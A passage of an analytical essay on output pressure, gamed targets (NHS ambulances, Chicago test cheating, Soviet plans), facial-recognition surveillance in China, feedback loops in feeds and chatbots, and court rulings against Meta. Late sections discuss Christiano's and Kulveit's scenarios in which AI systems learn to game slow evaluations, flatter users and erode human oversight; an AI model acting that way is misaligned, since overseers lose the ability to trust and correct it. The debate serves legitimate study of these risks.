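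Ye told Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, that people enjoyed the momentum while working but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back. She described how extra effort could become expected, which would push people to do still more. This is a plausible route into a rat race, but the evidence comes from one firm and includes no comparison group.

Larger studies mostly find smaller changes. In a six-month experiment across 66 firms, people randomly given an AI tool for email and meetings spent two hours less on email each week if they used it, and worked less outside normal hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) combines Danish surveys with official records and rules out an average effect on hours or earnings of more than 2%. However, recorded hours can miss emails sent from home after work.

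*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers. Those who had used AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average. People who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation was 0.008). The researchers conclude that workers mostly spent the saved time on leisure during the working day. These results rest on workers' own estimates, but they are close to the opposite of the Berkeley findings.

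One explanation is that workers can keep the time they save if their employer can't see it. A Korean office worker who finishes a report an hour early may be able to read the news, whereas a packer whose screen counts the seconds cannot. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. It used Americans' time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure, partly because of better monitoring. An earlier version of the paper found a stronger effect where competition left workers with little bargaining power. The data end about a year after ChatGPT appeared, and exposed occupations may differ from others in ways the diaries don't record.

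### Selecting for publications

Scientists have more freedom than packers, but they also compete to produce more, because universities use publication counts to decide whom to hire and promote. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath showed how this competition could lower research standards even if no scientist chose to work less carefully.

Their model contains 100 laboratories. Each has a level of effort, e, which stands for how carefully it works. Careful work takes time, so more effort means fewer studies. It also produces fewer false positives, which are results that appear to show something that is not there. If W is the chance of detecting a true effect, the chance of a false positive is

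α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

Laboratories earn credit for publishing. When an old laboratory closes, a new one replaces it by copying a successful laboratory's methods, with small random changes. No laboratory changes its own methods to earn more credit.

The model starts with W at 0.8 and effort at 75, which together give a false positive rate of 5%. One hypothesis in ten is true. The next table uses these values to compare a careful laboratory with one at the lowest effort over 1,000 rounds.

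| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 625 | 1,000 |
| True findings | 50 | 80 |
| False findings | 28 | 600 |
| Share of findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory has nearly nine times as many findings to publish, so new laboratories copy it and average effort falls. It also makes more true discoveries, but readers have to find them among 600 false ones. Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat each other's studies and punished those whose findings failed to replicate. This slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it, because careless laboratories that had not yet been caught had still published the most.

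The model assumes that nobody who hires scientists can judge the quality of their work, which is too pessimistic. Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed 60 years of research on statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. In the social and behavioural sciences, the average power to detect small effects was only about 24%, and it had not improved despite repeated calls for larger samples. This fits persistently low standards better than a steady decline.

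Standards can also improve. Kai Sassenberg and Lara Ditrich found in 2019 that social psychologists were using larger samples than in 2011, after a run of failed replications had embarrassed the field. They were also relying more on online studies and questionnaires, which make large samples easier to collect. Researchers therefore probably achieved some of the increase in sample size by sacrificing less visible qualities of their studies.

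AI makes papers less work to write, which increases the pressure on any system that counts them. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap and said moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

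Submissions still rose in October, to 42,152, Times Higher Education reported. This 4% increase was slightly larger than the average monthly growth of the previous two years, although October is a day longer than September. The limit may have affected few people, since most scientists do not write two papers a month and co-authors can take turns submitting. One month is too short to judge its effect. But the limit applies to only one server and leaves the incentive to write extra papers, because hiring committees can still count papers that appear elsewhere. The rise in submissions also does not prove that quality is declining, since AI helps people write good papers faster too.

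### When producing more makes people better off

The long-run record is a serious objection to the view that pressure for output is a trap. Economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimate that in 1870, full-time workers in what are now rich countries worked around 3,000 hours a year. The figure is now well below 2,000 in most of those countries, and incomes are many times higher. Employers pursued output throughout that period, often ruthlessly, and most people ended up with more money and more free time.

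One way to tell this kind of growth from a rat race is to ask what would be lost if everybody slowed down equally. If all associates billed 10% fewer hours, largely the same people would become partners, although clients would get less work done. If all scientists submitted half as many papers, much the same people would get the jobs. But if every textile mill in 1870 had run 10% slower, people would have had less cloth. The mills' extra effort produced something buyers wanted and could judge for themselves, whereas associates work their last few hours partly to outrank their colleagues.

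Most jobs are part useful work and part rat race. Customers get their parcels sooner if packers work faster, so a warehouse is not a pure rat race even when it ranks its workers. Whether its pace is harmful depends on whether customers would pay enough for the speed to make up for the workers' strained backs. Injury figures alone are not enough to judge that, and the workers who get hurt are not the customers who benefit.

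The historical gains in free time also depended on workers being able to use some of their higher productivity to work less. People can do this easily at home, where nobody ranks them. Blank, Schubert and Zhang found that households that adopted generative AI spent more time browsing for leisure and no less time on productive online tasks, which suggests they got more done in the same time and gained leisure elsewhere in the day.

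Shorter working hours have often required a joint rule. In the United States, the main one is the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, the only federal law on work schedules, according to Equitable Growth's *The economic causes and consequences of long work hours* (2016). It makes employers pay extra for overtime, so a firm that keeps its staff late has higher costs than one that sends them home. American hours had been falling for decades before 1938, so the law was not the only cause of shorter hours. It exempts many professionals, including lawyers, so a law firm pays no overtime when its associates stay late to impress the partners.

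## Targets, inspection and obedience

An overtime law shortens the working day only if employers follow it, so somebody has to check. Compliance can mean that an organisation meets its targets, such as a hospital's limit on waiting times, or that people obey an authority, for example by staying away from protests. In both cases the authority measures something, people respond, and the authority measures again. But a hospital usually compiles the figures that the government judges it by, so it can improve them without improving its service, whereas a person walking past a police camera has no similar control over the footage.

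### Waiting times in England

From 2001 the British government gave health service organisations in England a yearly star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted most. Managers with poor results risked losing their jobs, and the government published the ratings to shame them. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such system, so they are a useful comparison. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the English approach "targets and terror" and collected the results.

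| Measure | Without star ratings | With star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Patients spending over four hours in an English emergency department | 23% in 2002 | 5.3% in spring 2004 |
| Life-threatening calls reached within eight minutes, worst English ambulance services | About 40% in 1999–2000 | Nearly 70% in 2002–03 |
| Patients on the list who had waited over a year for planned admission, March 2003 | Scotland 10%, Wales 16%, Northern Ireland 22% | England almost none |

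The first row starts when the ratings were still fairly new. Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75% of these calls within eight minutes, but performance jumped only when the target began to count heavily towards a service's stars.

Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Normally the number of calls falls gradually as response times get longer, but these services reported a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. Suppose a service reaches 700 of its 1,000 urgent calls within eight minutes and another 60 between eight and nine minutes. If it records those 60 as eight minutes, its score rises from 70% to 76% and it meets the target, although its actual response times haven't changed.

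An honest service with the same ambulances would stay at 70% and get a worse rating. Bevan and Hood compare this to bad money driving out good, because honest managers learn that they are penalised for honesty. The police chief who would like to stop chasing the reported crime rate has the same problem.

Some emergency departments also brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring. Some left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. A separate target required hospitals to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, and some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

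In the worst case, which involved no false figures, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The hospital had moved effort from unmeasured to measured work, as the teacher with ten hours does under a bonus for test results.

### How much of the improvement was real

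Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real, because nobody had audited the figures systematically. Patient surveys, which give a rough idea, suggest that the official figures were too flattering, though patients also reported an improvement. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients said they had, up from 69% two years earlier.

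Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care. *New Zealand's emergency department target* notes that many commentators on the English case agree, pointing out that Scotland and Wales did not make similar progress. Gaming would have to be enormous to explain the whole difference in year-long waits, but spot checks at 41 English hospital organisations found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three.

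Evidence that the targets improved health is weaker. *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* cites a systematic review which found that the four-hour target did not consistently improve clinical outcomes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* reports that the government expected that meeting the eight-minute target could save as many as 1,800 people under 75 a year from fatal heart attacks. This forecast, used to justify the target, does not show how many lives were saved. Some probably were, because many ambulances did arrive sooner, but not where services only changed their recorded response times.

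The English system also remained open to change. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* describes how the government raised the four-hour target from 90% of patients to 98% by 2005. After an election, a new government cut it to 95% in 2010, and in 2011 it became one of several indicators. Managers could not escape the targets on their own, but ministers could change them.

### Test answers in Chicago

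Researchers have measured outright cheating more precisely in schools. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils answers to a state test, but we can't tell from one case how common this is. In 2003 the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt published an estimate for Chicago. They looked for classrooms where scores rose sharply one year and fell back the next, and where many pupils had given the same unlikely run of answers.

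Jacob and Levitt concluded that teachers or other staff cheated in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago elementary school classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they cheated. In 2002 the city retested about 120 classrooms and kept teachers away from the answer sheets. Scores fell by more than a year's worth of learning on average in the classrooms where Jacob and Levitt had suspected cheating. Classrooms whose large gains had looked genuine kept those gains.

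Most Chicago teachers therefore did not alter answers, even under pressure. But the method detects only crude cheating. It would miss a teacher who spent the whole spring drilling pupils for the test, which is legal and may harm them more than altered answers do.

### Soviet plan targets

The Soviet Union ran most of its economy on targets from the end of the 1920s. Planners told each factory how much to produce, and managers who met the target received a bonus worth 40% to 60% of their monthly salary, according to Linz's *Ratchet Effect*. A manager who beat the target earned more that year, but planners then based the next target on what the factory had achieved, without a matching increase in materials. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because targets went up easily and rarely came down. Bevan and Hood quote a remark from the 1950s that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105%,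 "but never 125 per cent".

An invented example shows why. A factory can make 120 tonnes a year, and its target is 100. The manager gets 50 points for meeting the target and 1 more for each tonne above it. Each year, planners set the next target at that year's output plus 2 tonnes, but never below the current target.

A manager who makes the factory's full 120 tonnes earns 70 points in the first year. The target then rises to 122, which the factory cannot reach, so the manager earns nothing from then on. A manager who only just meets each target makes 100 tonnes, then 102, 104, 106 and 108, and earns 50 points every year. Hiding capacity therefore earns 250 points over five years, compared with 70 for revealing it.

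Both sides would do better if planners fixed the target at 100 tonnes for good and the manager believed them. The factory would then make 120 tonnes every year, raising five years' output from 520 tonnes to 600 and the manager's bonuses from 250 points to 350. But once planners had seen 120 tonnes, they could raise the target to 120 and save 20 points a year on the bonus. A manager who expects this will go on hiding capacity, whatever the planners promise. If the planners keep their word anyway, output stays at 100 tonnes instead of rising by 2 tonnes a year, so neither side can end the pattern alone.

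Planners knew that factories produced less than they could. Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, notes that officials who suspected factories of hoarding workers changed the incentives because monitoring how hard people worked would have cost too much. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, formally analyse the same problem, with a planner who revises the scheme over time using what it learns from the firm's performance. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, considers this practice almost universal in economic planning, so it isn't unique to the Soviet Union.

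It is less certain how strictly planners applied the ratchet. The economist David Granick argued in 1980 that Soviet statistics showed no ratchet. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* (1982) disputes this, using East German data in which planners adjusted targets partly in response to performance. If planners adjusted targets only part of the way, managers would still have had a reason to hold back, though a weaker one than in the example.

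Managers also ordered more materials than they needed, stored some, and traded the rest with other factories for cash or favours. Kontorovich and Shlapentokh (1986), in *Organizational Innovation*, argue that such informal and often illegal dealing helped the planned economy work, since a factory with no steel could still meet its target if its manager knew someone who could supply it. Stricter enforcement of the rules might have reduced output.

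A factory manager who missed a target could lie about output. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) uses party and court records to study managers who reported goods that did not exist. Small exaggerations were common and usually went unpunished. Managers needed help with larger ones, because a customer would notice if goods did not arrive. Local party officials often helped, since their own careers depended on the same figures.

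The most famous case began in December 1958 with a campaign to match American meat consumption per person. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in the province of Riazan, promised enormous increases, and other regions copied him. Farms slaughtered much of their livestock, including horses, and officials counted some deliveries several times as the meat moved between provinces. For a while the reports were remarkably good, but the meat did not reach consumers. The scandal became public in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself.

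The basic arrangement survived that scandal and lasted about sixty years. In the late 1980s the government tried to end the ratchet by setting plans for five years at a time. Linz reports that the ratchet continued, because bonuses still depended mainly on yearly targets and factories still relied on one another for supplies. Supporting the claim about a harmful equilibrium requires evidence like this, in which people tried to leave a bad arrangement and ended up back in it.

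The economy grew while this went on. Harrison (2002) estimates that output per person rose fivefold between 1928 and 1987, and finds that productivity returned to its trend after frequent and sometimes large shocks. Growth slowed in the mid-1970s but stayed positive until shortly before the collapse that began in 1990. Soviet planning is therefore the closest historical match to a society that works, grows and still serves people worse than it could. But the ratchet was only one of its faults. The state also owned nearly all the factories and punished people who worked for anyone else, so we can't tell from its record how long a target system would last in a country where people could vote it out.

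### Which checks limited gaming

Regular checks by people who gain nothing from good figures seem to work best. Levitt later reported that cheating in Chicago fell by more than 30% in the year after the retests, by which time the city had dismissed some of the teachers. In England, two sources that did not depend on the managers whose jobs were at stake revealed problems with the figures. Inspectors who visited ambulance services found the corrected response times, and patient surveys showed that the emergency figures were too good.

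Harsh punishment without regular checks did less to stop false reporting. A secret Soviet decree of July 1946 ordered courts to act against false plan reports. Between October 1946 and January 1947 they convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted, and four of those convicted under the campaign received death sentences. Yet false reporting remained common enough to produce the Riazan scandal, and in 1989 a Soviet statistical official still described it as "a system". Colleagues were best placed to expose it, but they could expect retaliation if they spoke up.

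England had a milder version of the same weakness. Ministers had promised shorter waits and gained from good figures, so they had little reason to look hard for false ones. Bevan and Hood recommend an independent audit of the data, more visits by inspectors, and some randomness in what inspectors check and when. They compare the randomness to speed cameras, since drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. The proposals are sensible, but Bevan and Hood did not test them.

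Using many measures did not solve the problem by itself. The English ratings used about 50 measures, but managers concentrated on the few that mattered most. A hospital could earn three stars while one of its departments was scandalously bad, and researchers found no relationship between stars and the quality of intensive care for adults. A wide range of measures probably helps only if managers can't tell which ones will decide their rating.

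### The cost of making people obey

Obedience also depends on checking. Harrison (2002) cites research on British and American food controls during the Second World War. Britain enforced its rules strictly, prosecuting even small offences, and people broadly accepted the system as fair. The United States spent too little on enforcement, rule-breaking became widespread, and the system decayed. Enforced obedience can therefore benefit people, for example by giving everyone a fair share of food.

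Watching people used to require a great many other people. A government that can do it with cameras and software needs fewer, so AI could make obedience much cheaper to enforce. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied this in China using three sets of records:

- 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news reports mentioned between 2014 and 2020
- nearly three million government purchasing contracts, from which they picked out police and other security agencies' purchases of facial recognition
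- the software that 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms registered with the government

Researchers tested whether unrest leads local governments to buy facial recognition, whether the technology then reduces unrest, and whether the contracts help firms develop new products.

| Link | Main result |
|---|---|
| Unrest to purchases | One standard deviation more unrest was followed by about 0.2 standard deviations more purchases in the next quarter |
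| Purchases to less unrest | One standard deviation more facial recognition weakened the effect of weather that favours unrest by about a quarter |
| Purchases to new products | Firms produced about 10 more software products within two years of a first contract, an increase of 49% |

The second link is the hardest to measure because places with a lot of unrest buy more facial recognition, so a simple comparison could make the technology seem to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, such as thunder, which affects whether a protest happens in a given place when people are protesting elsewhere in China. If favourable weather normally brought four extra incidents, a place with one standard deviation more facial recognition would have about three. Where the police had also bought cameras, the reduction was more than half.

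Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. This makes it less likely that the result for police purchases only reflects better government in places that buy a lot of technology. The police estimate is imprecise, though, and two of its four versions meet only a loose standard of statistical significance. Police forces that bought the technology also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

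The third link goes beyond surveillance, since about half of the extra software was for commercial customers such as shops. Beraja and colleagues compared firms with police contracts to firms whose first contracts came from non-police bodies in places with similar unrest. The police contractors produced 4 to 10 more products, depending on the method, and were more likely to start exporting. One probable reason is that police work gave them access to huge amounts of data. Rival firms without contracts did not seem to lose out.

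### Mutual reinforcement and welfare

Beraja and colleagues conclude that facial recognition and authoritarian rule can strengthen each other, because the technology helps the government keep control and the government's purchases help firms improve the technology. They suggest that this could support a lasting equilibrium, but not that it must, since a government that can seize a successful firm also discourages people from building one. They also do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

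The evidence for each link is stronger than the evidence for the whole cycle. Beraja and colleagues did not test whether the new software that followed a contract made the police better at preventing the next protest. If unrest prompts purchases and purchases reduce unrest, the cycle should also slow, because less unrest leaves less reason to buy more. Firms would then need other customers to keep improving, and the commercial software and exports suggest that some have found them.

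The study does not estimate whether people are better or worse off. Shops presumably benefit from better software, and residents may be glad if a violent protest is prevented. But the unrest in the data includes demands for material aid and for changes in policy or leadership. If villagers stop protesting about a polluted river because a camera might identify them, recorded unrest falls and the river stays polluted. Their silence may also hide opinions that would matter later in a sudden revolution.

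Preventing protests can also harm the government. Some researchers argue that reports of local protests help China's leaders find out which local officials are doing badly. A local official who uses facial recognition to prevent protests can look successful without fixing anything, like an ambulance service that alters its recorded response times. But patients in England could report in a survey how long they had waited, whereas people who are afraid to protest may also be afraid to answer a survey honestly.

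## Whether markets, voters and courts correct the harm

Democracies can correct harm without protest. Customers can leave a bad product, voters can change the law, and courts can make a company pay for the damage it does. The argument that these corrections will fail starts from the claim that the systems influence the customers, voters and jurors who judge them.

### Feeds that change tastes

When a bank decides that an applicant is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative because acting on them changes the outcome. Companies usually deal with the resulting errors by retraining the model on new data.

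Suppose a feed can serve any amount of outrage, θ. Users' average taste for outrage would be 1 without the feed's influence, and is 1 + 0.5θ with it. In each round, the company measures this average and then serves exactly that amount of outrage.

| Round | Outrage served | Average taste afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Eventually | 2 | 2 |

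The feed settles at 2, where it fits users' tastes perfectly, but only because it has moved their tastes from 1 to 2. This outcome is also stable. If the feed served 5 for one round, their tastes would rise to 3.5, and retraining would then bring both the feed and tastes back towards 2.

A company that tried to undo the change would appear to be doing worse. If it served 1, the amount people originally wanted, they would find the feed too mild because their taste would be 1.5. Satisfaction survey results would support going back to 2.

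The size of the shift depends on how strongly people react. If the 0.5 were 0.1, the feed would settle at about 1.11, which is hardly a shift. At 0.9 it would settle at 10, and at 1 or above it would never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that, in general, retraining reaches a single stable point if the measure of error has a suitable shape and people react weakly enough. Otherwise it is not guaranteed to settle.

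A company that accounts for its own influence on users may push them further than simple retraining would. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a feed. Suppose 70% of young users and 30% of older users would click on a video if the feed predicted 50% for everyone. Each 10 points the feed adds to its prediction for young users raises their actual rate by 2 points, and each 10 points it subtracts for older users lowers theirs by 2. Retraining settles on a prediction of 75% for young users, which is correct. If the feed predicted 83% instead, only 77% would click, but the average squared error would fall from 0.188 to 0.183 because the two groups would behave more differently and be easier to predict.

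In these models, people react in a fixed way, so their tastes return to 1 if the company switches the feed off. Real tastes may not return, since people who left X's algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had found there. But most trials of altered feeds found little change in attitudes, which suggests a reaction closer to 0.1 than to 0.9, at least when the feed changes for one user at a time. Changing people's tastes also isn't always harmful. For example, a music service changes its listeners' tastes when it gets them to like jazz.

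### Opinions that return through a chatbot

A chatbot can learn opinions from its users and repeat them back. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether this could leave a whole population certain of something false. In their mathematical model, people all estimate the same number, using a steady supply of imperfect evidence and an AI system that learns from everyone's opinions. They treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told it earlier. They therefore count some evidence twice and become too confident, and the AI then learns from that confidence.

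With one AI and N − 1 users, the result depends on

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂,

where λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives each user's opinion and λ₂ is how much weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is more than 1, they become confident of a wrong answer.

Suppose there are 100 users. If both weights are 0.05, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, so the recycled confidence shrinks to a quarter of its size with each cycle, and new evidence outweighs it. If both are 0.2, the product is 4, so the recycled confidence quadruples with each cycle, and people's early mistakes soon outweigh anything they learn later.

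As Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. Tiny weights may therefore not be enough, even with millions of users. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit debates. The same model also played an expert who knew only what the 100 believed. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. This is not very surprising, since the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence.

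The evidence from real conversations is mixed. One study analysed about 840,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. The variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what people wrote fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a newer version of a model replaced an older one, as would be expected if the new version had absorbed users' opinions. Among the heaviest users, all six measures declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

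Qiu and colleagues don't know why the drops occurred. People who write about a narrower range of ideas may not agree with each other more than before, and the data cannot show whether their beliefs became less accurate. The study is a reason to run experiments, which chatbot companies could do fairly easily, but it doesn't show that chatbots have locked in any belief.

### Repairs that need measures of their own

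In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects that even when people notice a problem, fixing it will get harder as society becomes too complex for anyone to work out a fix by reasoning. People would then have to find fixes by trial and error, keeping those that score well on something measurable. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals would also work against any large fix.

For instance, a regulator might order platforms to reduce distress among teenagers and judge the results by a monthly survey. A platform could pass by making teenagers happier, or by showing them something cheerful just before the survey. If the regulator buys an AI system to detect the second tactic, it must also judge whether the system works, perhaps by counting the violations reported. The supplier then has a reason to build a system that reports many small violations and neglects the ones that are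 hard to find.

England's waiting-time targets were also a repair, and ambulance services and hospitals gamed them. But inspectors and patient surveys exposed much of the gaming, and anyone could understand their findings. Christiano's argument therefore requires both imperfect repairs and a time when people no longer have any independent check that they understand.

### When institutions need people less

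Institutions may also become less willing to correct harm. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI could lead to *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI. They point out that institutions serve people not only because of votes and purchases, but also because companies need workers and states need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and some consent. An institution that treats these people badly enough stops working. If AI can do their jobs, that protection weakens, even if everyone keeps the right to vote.

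Suppose a state collects 100 points in tax, 70 of them from workers' wages. If a tenth of workers go on strike for a year, the state loses 7 points. If AI companies later pay 80 of the 100 points and workers only 20, the same strike costs the state 2 points, and a threat by the AI companies to move abroad becomes much more serious.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. For example, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on influencing culture and politics, and the resulting laws may let them replace more people.

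People can have influence without being needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions, partly because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. But these states still depend on most of their other citizens, so pensions can't show how much votes would achieve if the state hardly needed anyone's work.

### Reasons to expect correction

In the 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex method, a procedure for finding the best combination of quantities within given limits. He used it to plan his own diet, and the first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar, the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. A few attempts later, he gave up and chose a common-sense diet.

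A pseudonymous writer, Grue_Slinky, used this story in 2019 to argue that people notice bad optimisation. They try a new method on everything, see where it gives silly answers and stop using it there. Computers have spread for decades, and people still care about love and justice. Grue_Slinky also asked why so little harm of the kind Christiano describes had appeared by the end of the 2010s, when machine learning was already common. Grue_Slinky further objected that AI has many limitations, such as needing a lot of data, and that difficulty with unmeasurable goals may not be the most important one.

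Dantzig could see that the diet was absurd, and he could reject it before eating anything. People who get flattering advice from a chatbot often can't see what is wrong with it, because they tend to rate flattering answers higher. Users of a feed can't reject it before it affects them, because it does so as soon as they see it. The vinegar story is therefore good evidence that people correct obvious mistakes in advice, but weaker evidence that they correct mistakes they enjoy or do not recognise.

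Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that the systems in Christiano's story would behave as he describes. A narrow system such as a feed algorithm doesn't plan ahead, so it is unlikely to steer a society over decades. A system that understands the world well enough to do that would not have to rely on trial and error. It might learn to follow instructions, including instructions to pursue things that are hard to measure.

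Christiano replied that humans do the trial and error. People who don't understand how a system works can only choose it by its results. A system trained to follow instructions might also learn to do whatever the person giving them would rate highly, which is not always what that person wants.

Ngo and Christiano disagreed most clearly about tests that are too slow to use in training. Training requires a huge number of quick judgements, but a developer can also follow a few of a system's decisions for a year and see how they turn out. Ngo expected these slower tests to expose problems, because the system would not have trained on them and so would not have learned to game them. Christiano expected developers to keep changing their systems until they passed the slower tests, so those tests would become targets too. He considered the question open, and thought methods for teaching AI to pursue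 harder goals would probably succeed.

Ngo also pointed out that politicians ignore most of economists' advice on raising national income, so the pressure on them to pursue measurable goals can't be very strong. Christiano answered that companies do pursue measurable goals such as money and growth, even over long periods.

Christiano conceded that Facebook's feed does not steer society towards polarisation in any meaningful sense, any more than a toaster steers the world towards toast. Courts and parliaments could therefore correct today's platforms and still fail to correct the far more capable systems in his story.

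Jedlička (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026) criticises accounts of gradual decline, including Kulveit and colleagues', for counting only the feedback that makes things worse. People also organise against changes they dislike. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and striking American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than earlier groups. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which makes a worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

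These examples of resistance don't show that it works. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. Some people will also defend the AI industry because their income depends on it, so the result could be a long conflict without repairing the harm. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to use AI to keep a possible revolution under control. The evidence that facial recognition reduced unrest in China makes this more plausible, although preventing a local protest is much easier than stopping a revolution.

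### Verdicts against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, American juries found against large platforms on two consecutive days. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after concluding that the company knowingly harmed children's mental health and hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its services. In Los Angeles, a jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

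American law protects companies from liability for what their users post. The Los Angeles plaintiff's lawyers avoided this protection by challenging features such as autoplay and infinite scroll (a feed that never ends), according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in June. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube appealed less than a week later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

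The verdict doesn't require either company to change its product. It could still influence thousands of similar lawsuits. If a thousand plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe $6 billion, which would give them a strong financial reason to change the features that lose them cases.

The New Mexico case went further. In August a judge, Bryan Biedscheid, compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to their pollution. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million, which will go towards state programmes, according to Moon (2026), in *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) lists the changes he ordered, including:

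- a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, or about three hours a day
- restrictions on AI chatbots
- warnings on the platforms
- hidden like counts

Hiding like counts may matter more than it seems to, because according to *Bad Networks* such displays intensify the competition for status that puts people who stay away at a disadvantage. The other changes mostly limit how long children use the product or tell them about its risks.

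Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations. He wrote that other platforms use them too, so restricting only Meta would harm the company. A law firm has a similar reason not to cut its lawyers' hours before its rivals do. A court can't easily solve this problem when only one company is before it, but a legislature can set a rule for the whole industry.

The judge may have overestimated the cost of changing recommendations. When Stray and colleagues changed how feeds were ranked, the time people spent on Facebook fell by only 22 seconds a day. But that experiment was about divisive posts, and removing infinite scroll could cost Meta a lot more.

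The August order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal. The fines total $942 million, which is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit. That profit was about $60 billion, and investors seemed unconcerned by the fines, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

In October, another New Mexico judge imposed a much larger penalty in a separate case, ordering Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation (Scripps News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). The jury had counted 43,899,720 violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the judge reduced the resulting $219 billion, but that the amount owed grows by 15% a year.

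This judgment equals about five months of Meta's 2025 profit, which is large enough for any company to take seriously. But it punishes Meta for misleading people, so the company could avoid a similar penalty by describing Facebook more accurately, without changing how it ranks posts.

### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required all the large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty for breaking the limit. The regulator, eSafety, considers that the law covers ten well-known platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

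The first figures came from eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026), which reported that companies had removed access to these accounts in the first half of December. The commissioner said she was "very pleased". But the number of closed accounts is only a proxy for the number of children who have left, because one child can have several accounts and open new ones.

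eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a more direct measure. The regulator surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children before or around the time the law took effect, then about 1,000 of them again in March and April. The table combines the survey's main results with a figure for overall use from eSafety's summary.

| Survey result | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
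| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
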